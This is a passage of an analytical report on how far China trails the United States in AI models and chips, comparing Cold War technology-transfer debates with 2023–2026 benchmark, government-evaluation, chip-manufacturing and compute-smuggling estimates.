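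Years saved on individual projects don't convert easily into a shorter national lag either. Suppose stolen drawings cut the time a Soviet team needed to match a Western radar from ten years to seven. The West may have fielded a better radar during those seven years. Saving a year or two on each of several thousand projects would not necessarily shorten the national lag by even one year. The effect depends on which projects were holding Soviet industry back and how fast the West was moving.

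This helps explain why American officials reported a narrowing lead while other analysts reported a widening one. Gannes (1985), in *The Soviet Lag in High-Tech Defense*, wrote that the Soviet Union was in danger of falling further behind in microelectronics, where the Pentagon had just said the lead had narrowed most. In 1988 *Red vs. Blue*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reported that the Soviet Union had caught up or was closing in many military technologies but was still well behind in computers. *Gorbachev's Economy*, in the same magazine, quoted Douglas Kreshover, a CIA analyst, who expected the gap between Soviet and Western technology to widen in the 1990s unless Mikhail Gorbachev modernised Soviet industry.

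The CIA attributed the lag largely to causes within the Soviet Union. CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* blamed officials who restricted access to computers for fear of dissent, rivalries between ministries, and manufacturers that gave customers little support. CIA's *Longer Leadtimes* argued that dependence on imported equipment was itself a cause. Soviet engineers could study Western designs, but because they had not done the design work themselves, they were poorly prepared to take the technology further. Large-scale leakage could therefore coexist with a long and persistent lag. The intelligence agencies were evidently not satisfied with their own assessment, since CIA's *Prospects for Soviet Military Technology and Research and Development*, a follow-up to the 1983 estimate, said they were reanalysing the whole question of technology transfer.

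The argument about submarines was the most heated. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine, a Japanese company, sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling machines that could shape large propellers, and Kongsberg Våpenfabrikk, a Norwegian state-owned arms maker, supplied the controllers. The machines were on CoCom's restricted list, and the sellers misdescribed them to get them past export controls. When the sale became public in 1987, American officials blamed it for making Soviet submarines quieter, since a more precisely shaped propeller makes less noise. Some members of Congress estimated that regaining the advantage would cost as much as $30 billion.

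Sceptics pointed out that the Soviet Navy already had quieter submarines, of the Victor III class, in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived. They also pointed to John Walker, an American naval officer who had spied for Moscow since the late 1960s. His material had probably shown the Soviet Navy how easily the Americans could track its submarines. The propeller is also only one source of a submarine's noise. The machines may well have helped, but estimating how much they shortened the lead requires knowing how quiet the submarines would have been without them, and neither side could know that.

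A National Academies panel under Lew Allen, a former Air Force chief of staff, reviewed the control system in *Balancing the National Interest* (1987). Its best-known estimate was of the controls' cost to the American economy, about $9 billion in 1985, not of the length of the lead they protected. The National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* later updated the panel's evidence on Soviet acquisition to the beginning of 1990.

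Historians and commentators disagree about how much CoCom mattered. Asia Times says that the Soviet Union was at least seven years behind in electronics by the mid-1980s and gives CoCom part of the credit. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) cites a review of historical studies from the Hoover Institution that found no "substantial evidence" of a significant effect on Soviet technology. The domestic problems that the CIA described would have produced a Soviet lag even without controls, so the length of a lag doesn't by itself show that CoCom worked or that leakage has defeated the controls on China.

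### Estimates of the Chinese lag in AI since 2021

American officials have rarely given a figure for the Chinese lag in AI, and the figures that exist come mostly from private analysts.

- April 2021: Scott Berrier, the head of the Defense Intelligence Agency, told the Senate that China was a "peer or near-peer" in many research areas and among the world leaders in AI, as Janes reports. Air & Space Forces Magazine adds that he thought the United States, China or Russia might each take the lead in one or more fields over the next two decades.
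- October 2021: Nicolas Chaillan, who had just resigned as the US Air Force's chief software officer, said the United States had no "fighting chance" against China in 15 to 20 years, according to Tech Wire Asia (2021). Verdict reports his later clarification that the United States had not yet lost, although he also said that China was already leading in AI.
- March 2025: Gregory Allen of CSIS wrote that even very strict export controls were unlikely to keep the United States more than "a year or two" ahead, as Fortune (2025) reports.
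- May 2025: Recorded Future, a security company, estimated that Chinese models were three to six months behind and that the lag was shortening.
- June 2025: Sacks said that before DeepSeek, people had thought Chinese models were "years behind, and we realized that they are only months behind".
- April 2026: Kyle Chan, a researcher on Chinese technology, told a House committee that the best Chinese models lagged by "several months or more", according to the written testimony of Chan.
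- Late 2026: Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* gave a lag of three to six months, which it said might grow to nine as the United States closed loopholes in chip rental and American developers made distillation harder.

No one could calculate a trend from these estimates, because they describe different things. Berrier was describing research in general, and Chaillan was making a forecast. Allen's figure is a limit on the lead that controls could be expected to maintain, while the figures in months describe models already released.

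Sacks was describing a change in what people believed. If Chinese models had really been, say, three years behind in mid-2024 and six months behind in January 2025, their developers would have covered about three years of American progress in six or seven months. Epoch AI's index shows no such jump. The lag has averaged seven months since 2023, which includes the period when, according to Sacks, people thought it was years.

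According to City Journal, the earlier conventional wisdom put China years behind partly because US export controls had, at least on paper, cut Chinese companies off from the most advanced chips. People seem to have inferred a lag in models from a lag in chips. When R1 came out, they could compare the models directly, and the inference turned out to be wrong.

There was probably some real narrowing in 2024 as well. Abiri cites Stanford's AI Index, which found that the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one on Chatbot Arena fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Chatbot Arena users choose the better of two anonymous answers, and the site turns their votes into ratings. A percentage of a rating means little because the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. But at ratings of around 1,300, the two leads would be about 120 and 22 points. Under the rating formula,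 this would mean that users preferred the American model in 67% of comparisons at the start and 53% at the end. That is a substantial change in users' preferences, but it can't establish that a lag of months was previously a lag of eight years.

Abiri also notes that the gap on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 during 2024. This figure exaggerates the narrowing, because by then the test was too easy for the best models.

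The word "months" is imprecise, and Sacks used it in different arguments. In the Bloomberg interview, he cited a small lead to argue that strict export rules were pushing other countries towards Huawei. On another occasion, which 80,000 Hours quotes without a date, he argued against slowing American development by saying the United States was "only six to nine months ahead of China. So really, every month counts". Qian observes that people have continued to describe China as "catching up" even though evaluations over the past year have consistently shown its models behind. Someone who heard only these descriptions could easily conclude that the lead had been shrinking all along and must once have been very long.

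## How far Chinese and open-weight models trail the frontier

Most measurements put the best Chinese models four to eight months behind the best American ones. The estimates differ because they compare different groups of models on different tasks and use different rules for deciding when a model has caught up. Chinese models can be far behind on difficult work even when users' votes and rankings show almost no gap, as they sometimes do.

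### Chinese and open-weight models on Epoch's index

To get its seven-month average for China, Epoch AI took the best Chinese model available on each day since 2023 and calculated how long ago the best American model had passed its score. It counted scores within one point of each other as equal. The lag ranged from four to 14 months. It peaked in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023. When the data end, in December 2025, no Chinese model had beaten OpenAI's o3, released in April, so the lag was about eight months.

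The lag for open-weight models looks shorter than the lag for Chinese models. Epoch AI put it at three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and four months for January to May 2026. This seems odd at first, since nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight.

This is partly because the best open-weight models used to be American. Llama 2-70B, which Meta released in July 2023, scores 113 on the index, while Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model from that September, scores 102. By 2026 the highest-scoring open-weight models in Epoch's table were all Chinese, so estimates for open-weight models now cover much the same models as estimates for China.

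The other part is Epoch AI's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Because the scores are uncertain, Epoch resampled the test results many times and recalculated the index each time. It counted an open model as level with an older closed model if the open one came out ahead in as few as 5% of the recalculations. When Epoch instead required the open model to have the higher score in its main estimate, the average lag for 2026 rose from four months to six. The six-month figure also fits the average gap of 8 points better.

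Kimi K2.6 is a typical case. Moonshot AI, a Beijing company, released it on 20 April 2026, and it scores 151.6. The first American model to score higher was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, so the lag was five months. When K2.6 came out, the best American model was 6.1 points ahead. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, which widened the gap to 7.8 points but left the lag at five months.

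Epoch notes that even the stricter figure may be too low, since open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones.

### Tests by the American and British governments

Two government bodies test the models themselves instead of collecting published scores. One is CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the US Commerce Department, which found in 2025 that DeepSeek's models performed worse than American ones. Later that year, CAISI judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release on 6 November. CAISI also found it weaker than GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 on tasks where a model has to act over many steps, such as hacking and software engineering. Anthropic had released Opus 4 in May, almost six months before Kimi K2 Thinking.

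In 2026, CAISI began to estimate in months how far models trailed the frontier. In April, it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) covered a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released on 16 June. CAISI combined nine current benchmarks and several older ones into a single scale, using a method similar to Epoch's. On that scale, GLM-5.2 was about as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. In cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 from February 2026, a lag of four months.

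The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has looked only at cybersecurity. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two kinds of test from July 2026. The first consists of 70 short tasks, from some suited to a data analyst with some technical background to others that need ten years of cybersecurity experience. Each model got five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, and DeepSeek V4 Pro did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from five months earlier.

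The second kind of test is a simulated attack on a whole network. The main one, The Last Ones, has 32 steps and about 20 computers, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. DeepSeek V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also seven months older and was not among the best models at hacking even when it was new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has few such networks. A model may also stall because it cannot stick to a long plan, rather than because it cannot break into the next computer.

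Together, the AISI results give a lag of four to seven months. They don't account for price, which favours the trailing models. At the developers' advertised prices, a full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with DeepSeek for the price of one with Opus.

GLM-5.2 has the most measurements, and its lag depends heavily on the test. Z.ai claimed that the model fell between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding, which would mean a lag of at most two months. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used the index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, and found that GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4, released 3.4 months earlier. In the government tests, the lag was four, six and almost seven months. CAISI also checked the coding claim with PortBench, its own unpublished test,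 in which a model must rewrite a program in a different programming language. GLM-5.2 did significantly worse than Opus 4.6, which is older than both models Z.ai named.

These lags all refer to levels that the follower has already reached. In April 2026 the closed models Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had ever seen, and AISI warns that its figures don't predict how soon an open model will repeat them. Moonshot's Kimi K3, the next Chinese model to attract attention, did not repeat them. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, in which a model receives a flawed version of the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome and must build the most powerful attack it can. Kimi K3 scored 32%, ahead of GLM-5.2's 24%, but the leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder.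 Those models gained full control, meaning that they could run any code, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 did so on none.

The two institutes gave no lag in months for Kimi K3. Its hacking score is less certain than other models' scores because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

A model well behind the frontier can still be dangerous. Kimi K3 completed the 32-step network attack in one of its ten attempts, so UK AISI and CAISI consider it able to attack small, poorly defended companies once someone has given it access to their networks. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3, the successor to GLM-5.2, could build working attacks for roughly $1,000 each from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users.

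### Why other measures suggest near parity

Easy tests can hide the gap between Chinese and American models. In CAISI's assessment, GLM-5.2 scored 97.8% on a set of problems from a Stanford mathematics competition, within the 95.0% to 98.7% range of the three American models in the comparison. But on PortBench it scored 41.7%, compared with 60.7% for Claude Opus 4.8, 78.0% for GPT-5.5 and 80.1% for Mythos Preview.

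CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking show the same contrast. The model beat Claude Opus 4 on graduate-level science questions, 83.8% to 78.8%, but lost on CVE-Bench, one of the two hacking tests, 50.5% to 66.7%. Question-and-answer tests like the first are easier to prepare for, and they don't require a model to recover from its own mistakes over hours of work.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Moonshot released scores on 35 benchmarks with Kimi K3. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of them, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Fable 5 therefore came out ahead on most tests, even though Moonshot chose them. But these counts don't take into account the margins or how hard each test was.

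The most widely quoted evidence of parity comes from Arena, the voting site formerly called Chatbot Arena. Stanford's 2026 AI Index reports that the best American model led the best Chinese one by 2.7% on Arena, down from about 17% in 2023. These percentages are differences in ratings, which can be converted into expected shares of votes. If the top ratings were about 1,200 in 2023 and 1,500 in 2026, the American leads were about 200 and 40 points, and users would have preferred the American model in about 76% of comparisons in 2023 and 56% in 2026.

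A preference of 56% can mean two very different things. The American model might be slightly better at everything. Or the two models might be equally good on nine questions out of ten, where the votes split evenly, while the American model wins every time on the tenth:

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 100% = 55%

The vote can't distinguish these cases, and the second is a serious gap if the tenth question is the one that matters to a government. As models improve, all of them can answer more of what people ordinarily ask, so the vote would move towards 50% even if the gap on hard tasks stayed the same.

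Votes can show whether an answer is clear, useful and to the user's taste, qualities that matter commercially. They are a much worse measure of whether a long proof is valid or a program is secure, because most voters can't check. This probably explains why reactions to Kimi K3 differed so much. In July 2026 it beat Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's test of front-end coding, which produces the part of a website that users can see and judge for themselves. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) appeared the next day. A week later the American and British testers published the ExploitBench results, in which the leading American models scored more than twice as high as Kimi K3.

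### How a model's rank depends on when it comes out

Artificial Analysis ranked Kimi K3 third in July 2026, behind Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* reports that it had fallen to ninth by mid-September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released new models in the meantime, and those that scored higher moved it down the ranking.

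A model's rank doesn't show how far it trails the best model. The ninth-best model could be one point behind or 20, and a single company can fill several places with versions of the same model. Rankings also favor whoever released most recently, and journalists usually write about a model in the week it comes out. Someone who checked the table in July would have thought that China had almost caught up, but by September it would have seemed far behind.

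A lag also depends on when it is measured, though less erratically. It grows by one day every day until the follower releases something better. If a follower releases a new best model every three months, and each is five months behind at release, the lag climbs from five months to eight before dropping back to five, and averages six and a half. CAISI and AISI compare release dates, so they measure the lag at its lowest point, while Epoch averages over every day. This could explain some of the difference between AISI's four months and Epoch's stricter estimate of six.

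### Whether the lag has shrunk since 2023

The table lists the main measurements. It leaves out votes and ranks, which don't convert into time.

| Source | Models compared | Measure | Period or date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American | General index | 2023 to December 2025 | 7 months on average (4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed | General index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
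| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed | General index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 by the stricter rule) |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American frontier | CAISI's general tests | April 2026 | About 8 months |
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 and closed models | Artificial Analysis index | June 2026 | 3.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American frontier | CAISI's general tests | July 2026 | About 6 months |
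| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and American frontier | Cybersecurity only | July 2026 | About 4 months |
| AISI | Open-weight models of January to September 2025 and closed models | Cybersecurity only | 2025 | 6–10 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro and closed models | Cybersecurity only | July 2026 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed | Reasoning about furniture assembly | September 2026 | About 7 months |
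| Epoch AI | GLM-5.3 and closed models | Cybersecurity only | October 2026 | 6–7 months |

The lag shrank from more than a year in spring 2024 to about four months when R1 came out in January 2025. Open-weight models show a similar trend on WeirdML. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that Meta's open Llama-3-405B took more than a year to match GPT-4, whereas R1 took four months to become the first really capable open reasoning model. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also concluded, from other organisations' data, that the gap between open and closed models had narrowed over two years to between four and eight months.

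Since early 2025 the lag has gone up and down without a clear trend. On Epoch's index it was eight months in December 2025 and five months in April 2026, when Kimi K2.6 came out. AISI's cyber tests show that the lag narrowed between 2025 and mid-2026, and they are the best evidence of narrowing because the same institute ran similar tests in both years. Epoch's estimate for open-weight models suggests a slight widening, from a lag of three months until October 2025 to four months afterwards.

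Chinese developers have hardly gained on American ones when the gap is measured in points instead of months. In early November 2023, GPT-4 was 8.6 points ahead of Yi-34B, one of the strongest Chinese models of the time. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro was 8.7 points ahead of Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, and in April 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro was 7.8 points ahead of Kimi K2.6. The gap was clearly smaller in January 2025, when R1 was between 3 and 4 points behind OpenAI's o1, but it widened again within the year.

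Differences of one point are too small to be meaningful given the uncertainty in the scores, but the pattern fits the faster pace of progress since April 2024. A gap of 8.6 points equals a lag of about 13 months at the earlier pace and about seven months at the pace since then. Most of the fall in the lag since 2023 therefore seems to have come from faster progress in both countries rather than from Chinese developers narrowing the gap in scores.

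Limited evidence suggests that the lag grew in late 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates a lag of up to nine months, building on an estimate by Mozilla that put open-weight models three to six months behind in September. The article gives no calculation for the nine-month figure, which assumes that the tighter limits on chip rental and distillation work as expected. It also cites Epoch's estimate of six to seven months for GLM-5.3 as a gap in general intelligence, but that estimate covers only cybersecurity.

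The same article reports that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47, a gap of 18 points. In June the gap was 9 points, with Fable 5 at 60 and GLM-5.2 at 51, but the two gaps aren't directly comparable because Artificial Analysis changed its tests in between. The new tests probably explain most of the fall in the top Chinese score from 51 to 47, since Kimi K3 had already outscored earlier Chinese models in July. Some of the widening is probably real, because American companies released several stronger models that autumn, but these scores can't show how much.

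A lag of nine months is still plausible. Reuters reported that Z.ai had postponed its releases, and each month of delay adds a month to the lag if American companies keep to their schedules. A developer that was six months behind in September and released nothing better would be nine months behind in December. A nine-month lag would still be within the range since 2023, and the next strong Chinese model could reverse the increase in a day.

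### Mistral and users of a single consumer chip

Mistral, a French company that can buy American chips, reached a similar level of capability later than China's DeepSeek. Mistral Medium 3, released in May 2025, scores 134.9 in the December 2025 edition of Epoch AI's index. OpenAI's o1-mini had passed that level about eight months earlier, in September 2024. DeepSeek had released a version of its V3 model with a slightly higher score six weeks before Mistral Medium 3. This is only one Mistral model, and its score is uncertain, but unrestricted access to chips evidently doesn't guarantee a shorter lag than China's.

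In August 2025, Epoch AI found that models small enough for an individual to run on a gaming graphics card match the performance of frontier models within a year. The lag could be longer on practical work, because small models may owe more of their scores to tuning for public tests than large ones do.

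## How far China trails in chips, and how controlled computing power reaches it

China trails by four to eight months in AI models but by years in chips. Chinese factories are about six years behind TSMC, Huawei's best AI chip is three to four years behind Nvidia's, and Chinese lithography machines are even further behind. The gap in models is smaller because about two-thirds of the computing power Chinese developers use comes from American chips.

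### How far SMIC trails TSMC

The simplest way to measure the manufacturing lag is to compare when TSMC and SMIC each reached volume production at the same process generation. Names such as "7 nanometres" no longer describe any dimension of a chip, so the last row of the table compares the two companies by transistor density.

| Process | TSMC | SMIC | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 or 14 nanometres | 2015 | Late 2019 | About 4 years |
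| 7 nanometres | April 2018 | 2021 for a simple Bitcoin-mining chip, 2023 for a phone processor | 3–5 years |
| About 113 million transistors per square millimetre | 2019 | Late 2025 | About 6 years |

The density in the last row is Epoch AI's figure for N+3, SMIC's best process in mass production. Published densities vary with the method of counting, so the six-year figure could be off by about a year.

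The lag will probably grow. Epoch expects SMIC's next process, N+4, to increase density by about 20%, and Huawei's first AI chip made with it to arrive in late 2028. TSMC offered roughly that density in 2020, so the lag could reach eight years, or somewhat less if SMIC makes phone chips on N+4 first. The lags in the table have grown since 2019, but they would have shrunk if leakage had cut a manufacturing lead from 8–10 years to 2–4.

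### Why extreme-ultraviolet lithography is the limit

A lithography machine projects the pattern of a circuit onto a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive coating. The narrowest line it can print in one exposure is roughly

line width ≈ k × wavelength ÷ numerical aperture

The numerical aperture measures how wide a cone of light the optics collect, and k is about 0.3 in practice. The best machines China can legally buy are immersion deep-ultraviolet (DUV) machines, which have a film of water between the lens and the wafer. They use light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, which gives lines about 43 nanometres wide. Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres and have an aperture of 0.33, which gives lines about 12 nanometres wide.

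The finest wires in a 7-nanometre chip are about 20 nanometres wide. A factory without EUV has to split each fine layer into several coarser patterns and print them one after another. ChinaTechNews' *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026) puts the limit of this technique at 7 nanometres, and Epoch thinks SMIC can stretch it to the equivalent of 5. Every extra exposure takes machine time and has to line up with the previous one. The Ukrainian news site bin.ua's *Конкурент ASML* notes that alignment errors increase and fewer chips work. TSMC first used EUV in its 2019 process, whose density SMIC matched six years later.

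China has an EUV prototype. Jacobs, in *China may have reverse-engineered an EUV machine*, relays a Reuters report that a laboratory in Shenzhen completed it in early 2025 with help from former ASML engineers and parts from older machines. The prototype generated EUV light but had not produced working chips, and it still had not by August 2026, according to James (2026), in *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The official target for working chips is 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic.

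ASML took almost two decades to go from its first prototype in 2001 to commercial chips in 2019. A follower that can study finished machines should be quicker, but the mirrors are a serious obstacle. ASML's supplier, Zeiss, takes months to make and align them, and the Chinese substitutes are less accurate. Even on the official schedule, the first working chips would come nine years after TSMC's, and volume production would come much later. A lag of 8–10 years is therefore realistic for EUV lithography today.

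Progress on DUV machines has been faster than some forecasters expected. In July 2026, Li reported in *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes* (2026) that China had begun producing its own. ChinaTechNews contrasted this with a June forecast by the AI Futures Project, which had put commercial-scale production in the mid-2030s. The forecast may still prove right, because the volumes are tiny. James gives five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130, and bin.ua reports a plan for about 20 in 2027. Some critical parts still come from Japan. The new machines would help Chinese factories if they lost access to ASML's DUV machines, but they would not print finer lines.

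### Huawei's best chip compared with Nvidia's

David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told a Senate committee in June 2026 that Nvidia's leading AI chips were five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best, and that the gap could reach 17 times by 2027 (Feith, 2026, *AI and the American Dream*). The 2027 forecast comes from *China’s AI Chip Deficit* (McGuire, 2025), a Council on Foreign Relations comparison of the two companies' published roadmaps.

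Epoch used a later version of Huawei's roadmap and got similar numbers. Nvidia's B300 can do 13.5 quadrillion operations a second at 4-bit precision, 6.75 times the 2 quadrillion that Huawei's Ascend 950 can do. Epoch expects that ratio to reach about 17.5 in 2027. All these estimates rely on specifications that the companies published themselves, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

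A ratio of 17 is also close to the least favorable comparison for Huawei. Its next chip, the Ascend 960, should have twice the performance of the 950, but McGuire dates it to the last quarter of 2027. The gap would be widest just before that release and would then halve if Nvidia released nothing new in the meantime. Epoch assumes prices of about $40,000 for a B300 and $20,000 for the 950DT, the better version of the Ascend 950, which reduces Nvidia's advantage to 3.4 times per dollar. The two chips are level on memory bandwidth per dollar. Bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can fetch data, often limits how fast it can run a finished model.

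But Huawei's chips perform worse than their specifications suggest. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as bug-prone and poorly documented. On paper, the older Ascend 910C has about 77% of an H100's performance, but McGuire cites DeepSeek researchers who got 60%.

Huawei's 950DT does about half as many 8-bit operations a second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. That puts Huawei about four years behind, and Epoch expects the lag to stay at three to four years until at least 2030. In June 2025, David Sacks said it was no more than two years.

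Huawei looked less far behind in 2025 partly because TSMC had made many of its chips. A teardown of the 910C found South Korean memory and processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) from TSMC. McGuire says TSMC illicitly made nearly three million of these dies for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* counts about 600,000 Ascend 910Bs, which have one die each, and 650,000 910Cs, which have two. These chips needed 1.9 million dies, so TSMC could have supplied all of them even if a third of the dies it made were unusable.

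The Ascend 950 depends much more on SMIC, and it has only about two-thirds of the 910C's arithmetic performance. Huawei made the 950's dies smaller, probably because large dies are more likely to contain a defect. In a simple model, the share of dies without defects is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of defects per square centimetre and A is the die's area in square centimetres. If D were 0.3, 14% of the 910C's 665-square-millimetre dies would be free of defects, compared with 30% of the 950's dies, which are about 400 square millimetres.

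Huawei makes up for some of this by connecting more chips. Its CloudMatrix system links 384 Ascend 910Cs across 16 racks, while Nvidia's standard system links 72 chips in one rack. On paper, the Huawei system equals about 295 H100s and the Nvidia system, with B200 chips, about 180. But Huawei is short of chips, and each CloudMatrix uses more than five times as many as Nvidia's system.

### How much compute each company produces

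The amount of compute a company adds in a year depends on both the number of chips and the performance of each. Analysts usually express it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would do the same number of operations a second. For 2026, Epoch's estimates are:

- Huawei: 1.5 million chips, equal to 880,000 H100s
- Nvidia: 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is six to seven times as powerful, so its total output of computing power is 26 times Huawei's. Huawei's output is therefore just under 4% of Nvidia's, or 6% at the upper end of Epoch's range. Feith quotes a lower estimate from the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of 1–2% of American output. McGuire's median forecast for 2026 was under 3%.

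Huawei's main bottleneck is high-bandwidth memory, which has been under US export controls since December 2024. Epoch estimates that about half of the 1.5 million chips use slower memory and only 240,000 (16%) use Chinese high-bandwidth memory. The rest depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or obtained by smuggling.

Chinese memory production is growing quickly, but not enough for Huawei to come close to Nvidia's compute production by 2028. Epoch expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to fall from 73 times in 2026 to 11 times in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's advantage over Huawei in compute per gigabyte rises from nearly three times to nine times. Eleven times nine is about 100, so with only Chinese memory, Huawei would produce about 1% as much compute as Nvidia in 2028. If smugglers brought in ten times as much memory as China made that year, the share would rise to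 only 11%.

Some analysts are more optimistic about China. The consultancy Futurum, in *Escape Velocity*, expects Chinese AI chips to break free of foreign constraints in 2027 or 2028. It notes that Huawei's quarterly revenue from AI chips rose almost 14-fold in just over two years, to $4.73 billion. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) reports that Huawei expects growth of 60% in 2026, to $12 billion. But the 14-fold rise began from a very small base, in a market where the controls had removed Huawei's strongest competitor. Revenue is also a poor measure of performance, since Chinese customers who cannot buy Nvidia's best chips may pay high prices for worse ones.

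### Why estimates of total compute differ

Estimates of total American compute range from about 5 to 16 times China's. *The AI Weekly* (2026), from the Japanese bank MUFG, puts the American share of the world's frontier AI compute at 75% and China's at 15%. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* lists an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI compute added since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, or about 7 times as much. The estimate of 16 times comes from 80,000 Hours.

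These estimates differ partly in which chips they count as China's. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies have access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, about 14% of a world total of 20 million. More than a third of this is in data centres abroad. Excluding that portion lowers the share to 9%, and excluding smuggled chips as well lowers it to 7%. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* explains that Epoch's estimates of chip ownership leave out smuggled chips. Estimates based on known data centres are also limited by how little China discloses about its own, so the Federal Reserve (2026) treats its Chinese figures as lower bounds.

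The date of an estimate matters at least as much. Epoch expects Nvidia to produce 23 million H100-equivalents in 2026, more than ChinaTalk's figure for the whole world's existing stock. If 72% of both the existing stock and Nvidia's new chips are in the United States, and China adds only Huawei's output, the US-to-China ratio for chips located in each country rises from 8 to 1 to almost 12 to 1 in a year. Without smuggled chips, it reaches 14 to 1. So 16 to 1 is plausible for late 2026 if it leaves out smuggled and rented chips, while 5 to 1 is about right for all the chips Chinese companies could use at the start of the year.

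The lag of two to four years calculated earlier assumed a ratio of 16. With the same doubling times, a ratio of 5 would mean a lag of 14 to 28 months.

### Where China's computing power comes from

ChinaTalk counted the chips in each channel, roughly up to the end of 2025.

| Channel | H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
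| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million |

A second ChinaTalk estimate, based on the compute that Chinese companies would need to train and serve their models, also came to about 2.8 million, but ChinaTalk is confident of the total only to within an order of magnitude. American designs make up 68% of the total if all the rented chips are American. 80,000 Hours expects them to still make up about two-thirds at the end of 2027.

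#### Chips that the rules allowed

Before October 2022, Chinese companies could buy Nvidia's A100, and ChinaTalk estimates that they bought about 198,000. Nvidia then made two versions for China, the A800 and H800, which had slower links between chips but were nearly as fast as the A100 and H100. In the year before BIS restricted them, China bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s. The H800s alone provided almost twice as much compute as the A100s.

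The next chip, the H20, had about 15% of the H200's arithmetic performance. China bought 1.5 million of them, equal to only 224,000 H100s by the usual measure. That measure undervalues the H20, which has fast memory and may be better than the H100 at running finished models. 80,000 Hours reports that in 2026 Chinese companies also bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards for AI, which fall just below the export limits.

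Export controls did not cover these chips when China bought them, so the purchases were not leakage in the strict sense. They show how much computing power a rule lets through when its threshold is too high or measures the wrong property.

#### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the largest estimate of smuggling, a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That median would be about a third of the compute in China. CNAS (2025) gave a median of about 140,000 chips for 2024 alone.

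Epoch estimated the same quantity in two ways. The first counted chips that indictments and press investigations had reported leaving legitimate supply chains, then scaled up the count to allow for undetected cases. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China by the volume each was likely to handle. The median estimates were 530,000 and 700,000.

The known smuggling cases add up to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, but the biggest uncertainty is how much smuggling went undetected. The total would be about 375,000 if investigators had detected 80% of it, and three million if they had detected 10%. Epoch considers detection rates across that range. It also discounts the known cases because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China.

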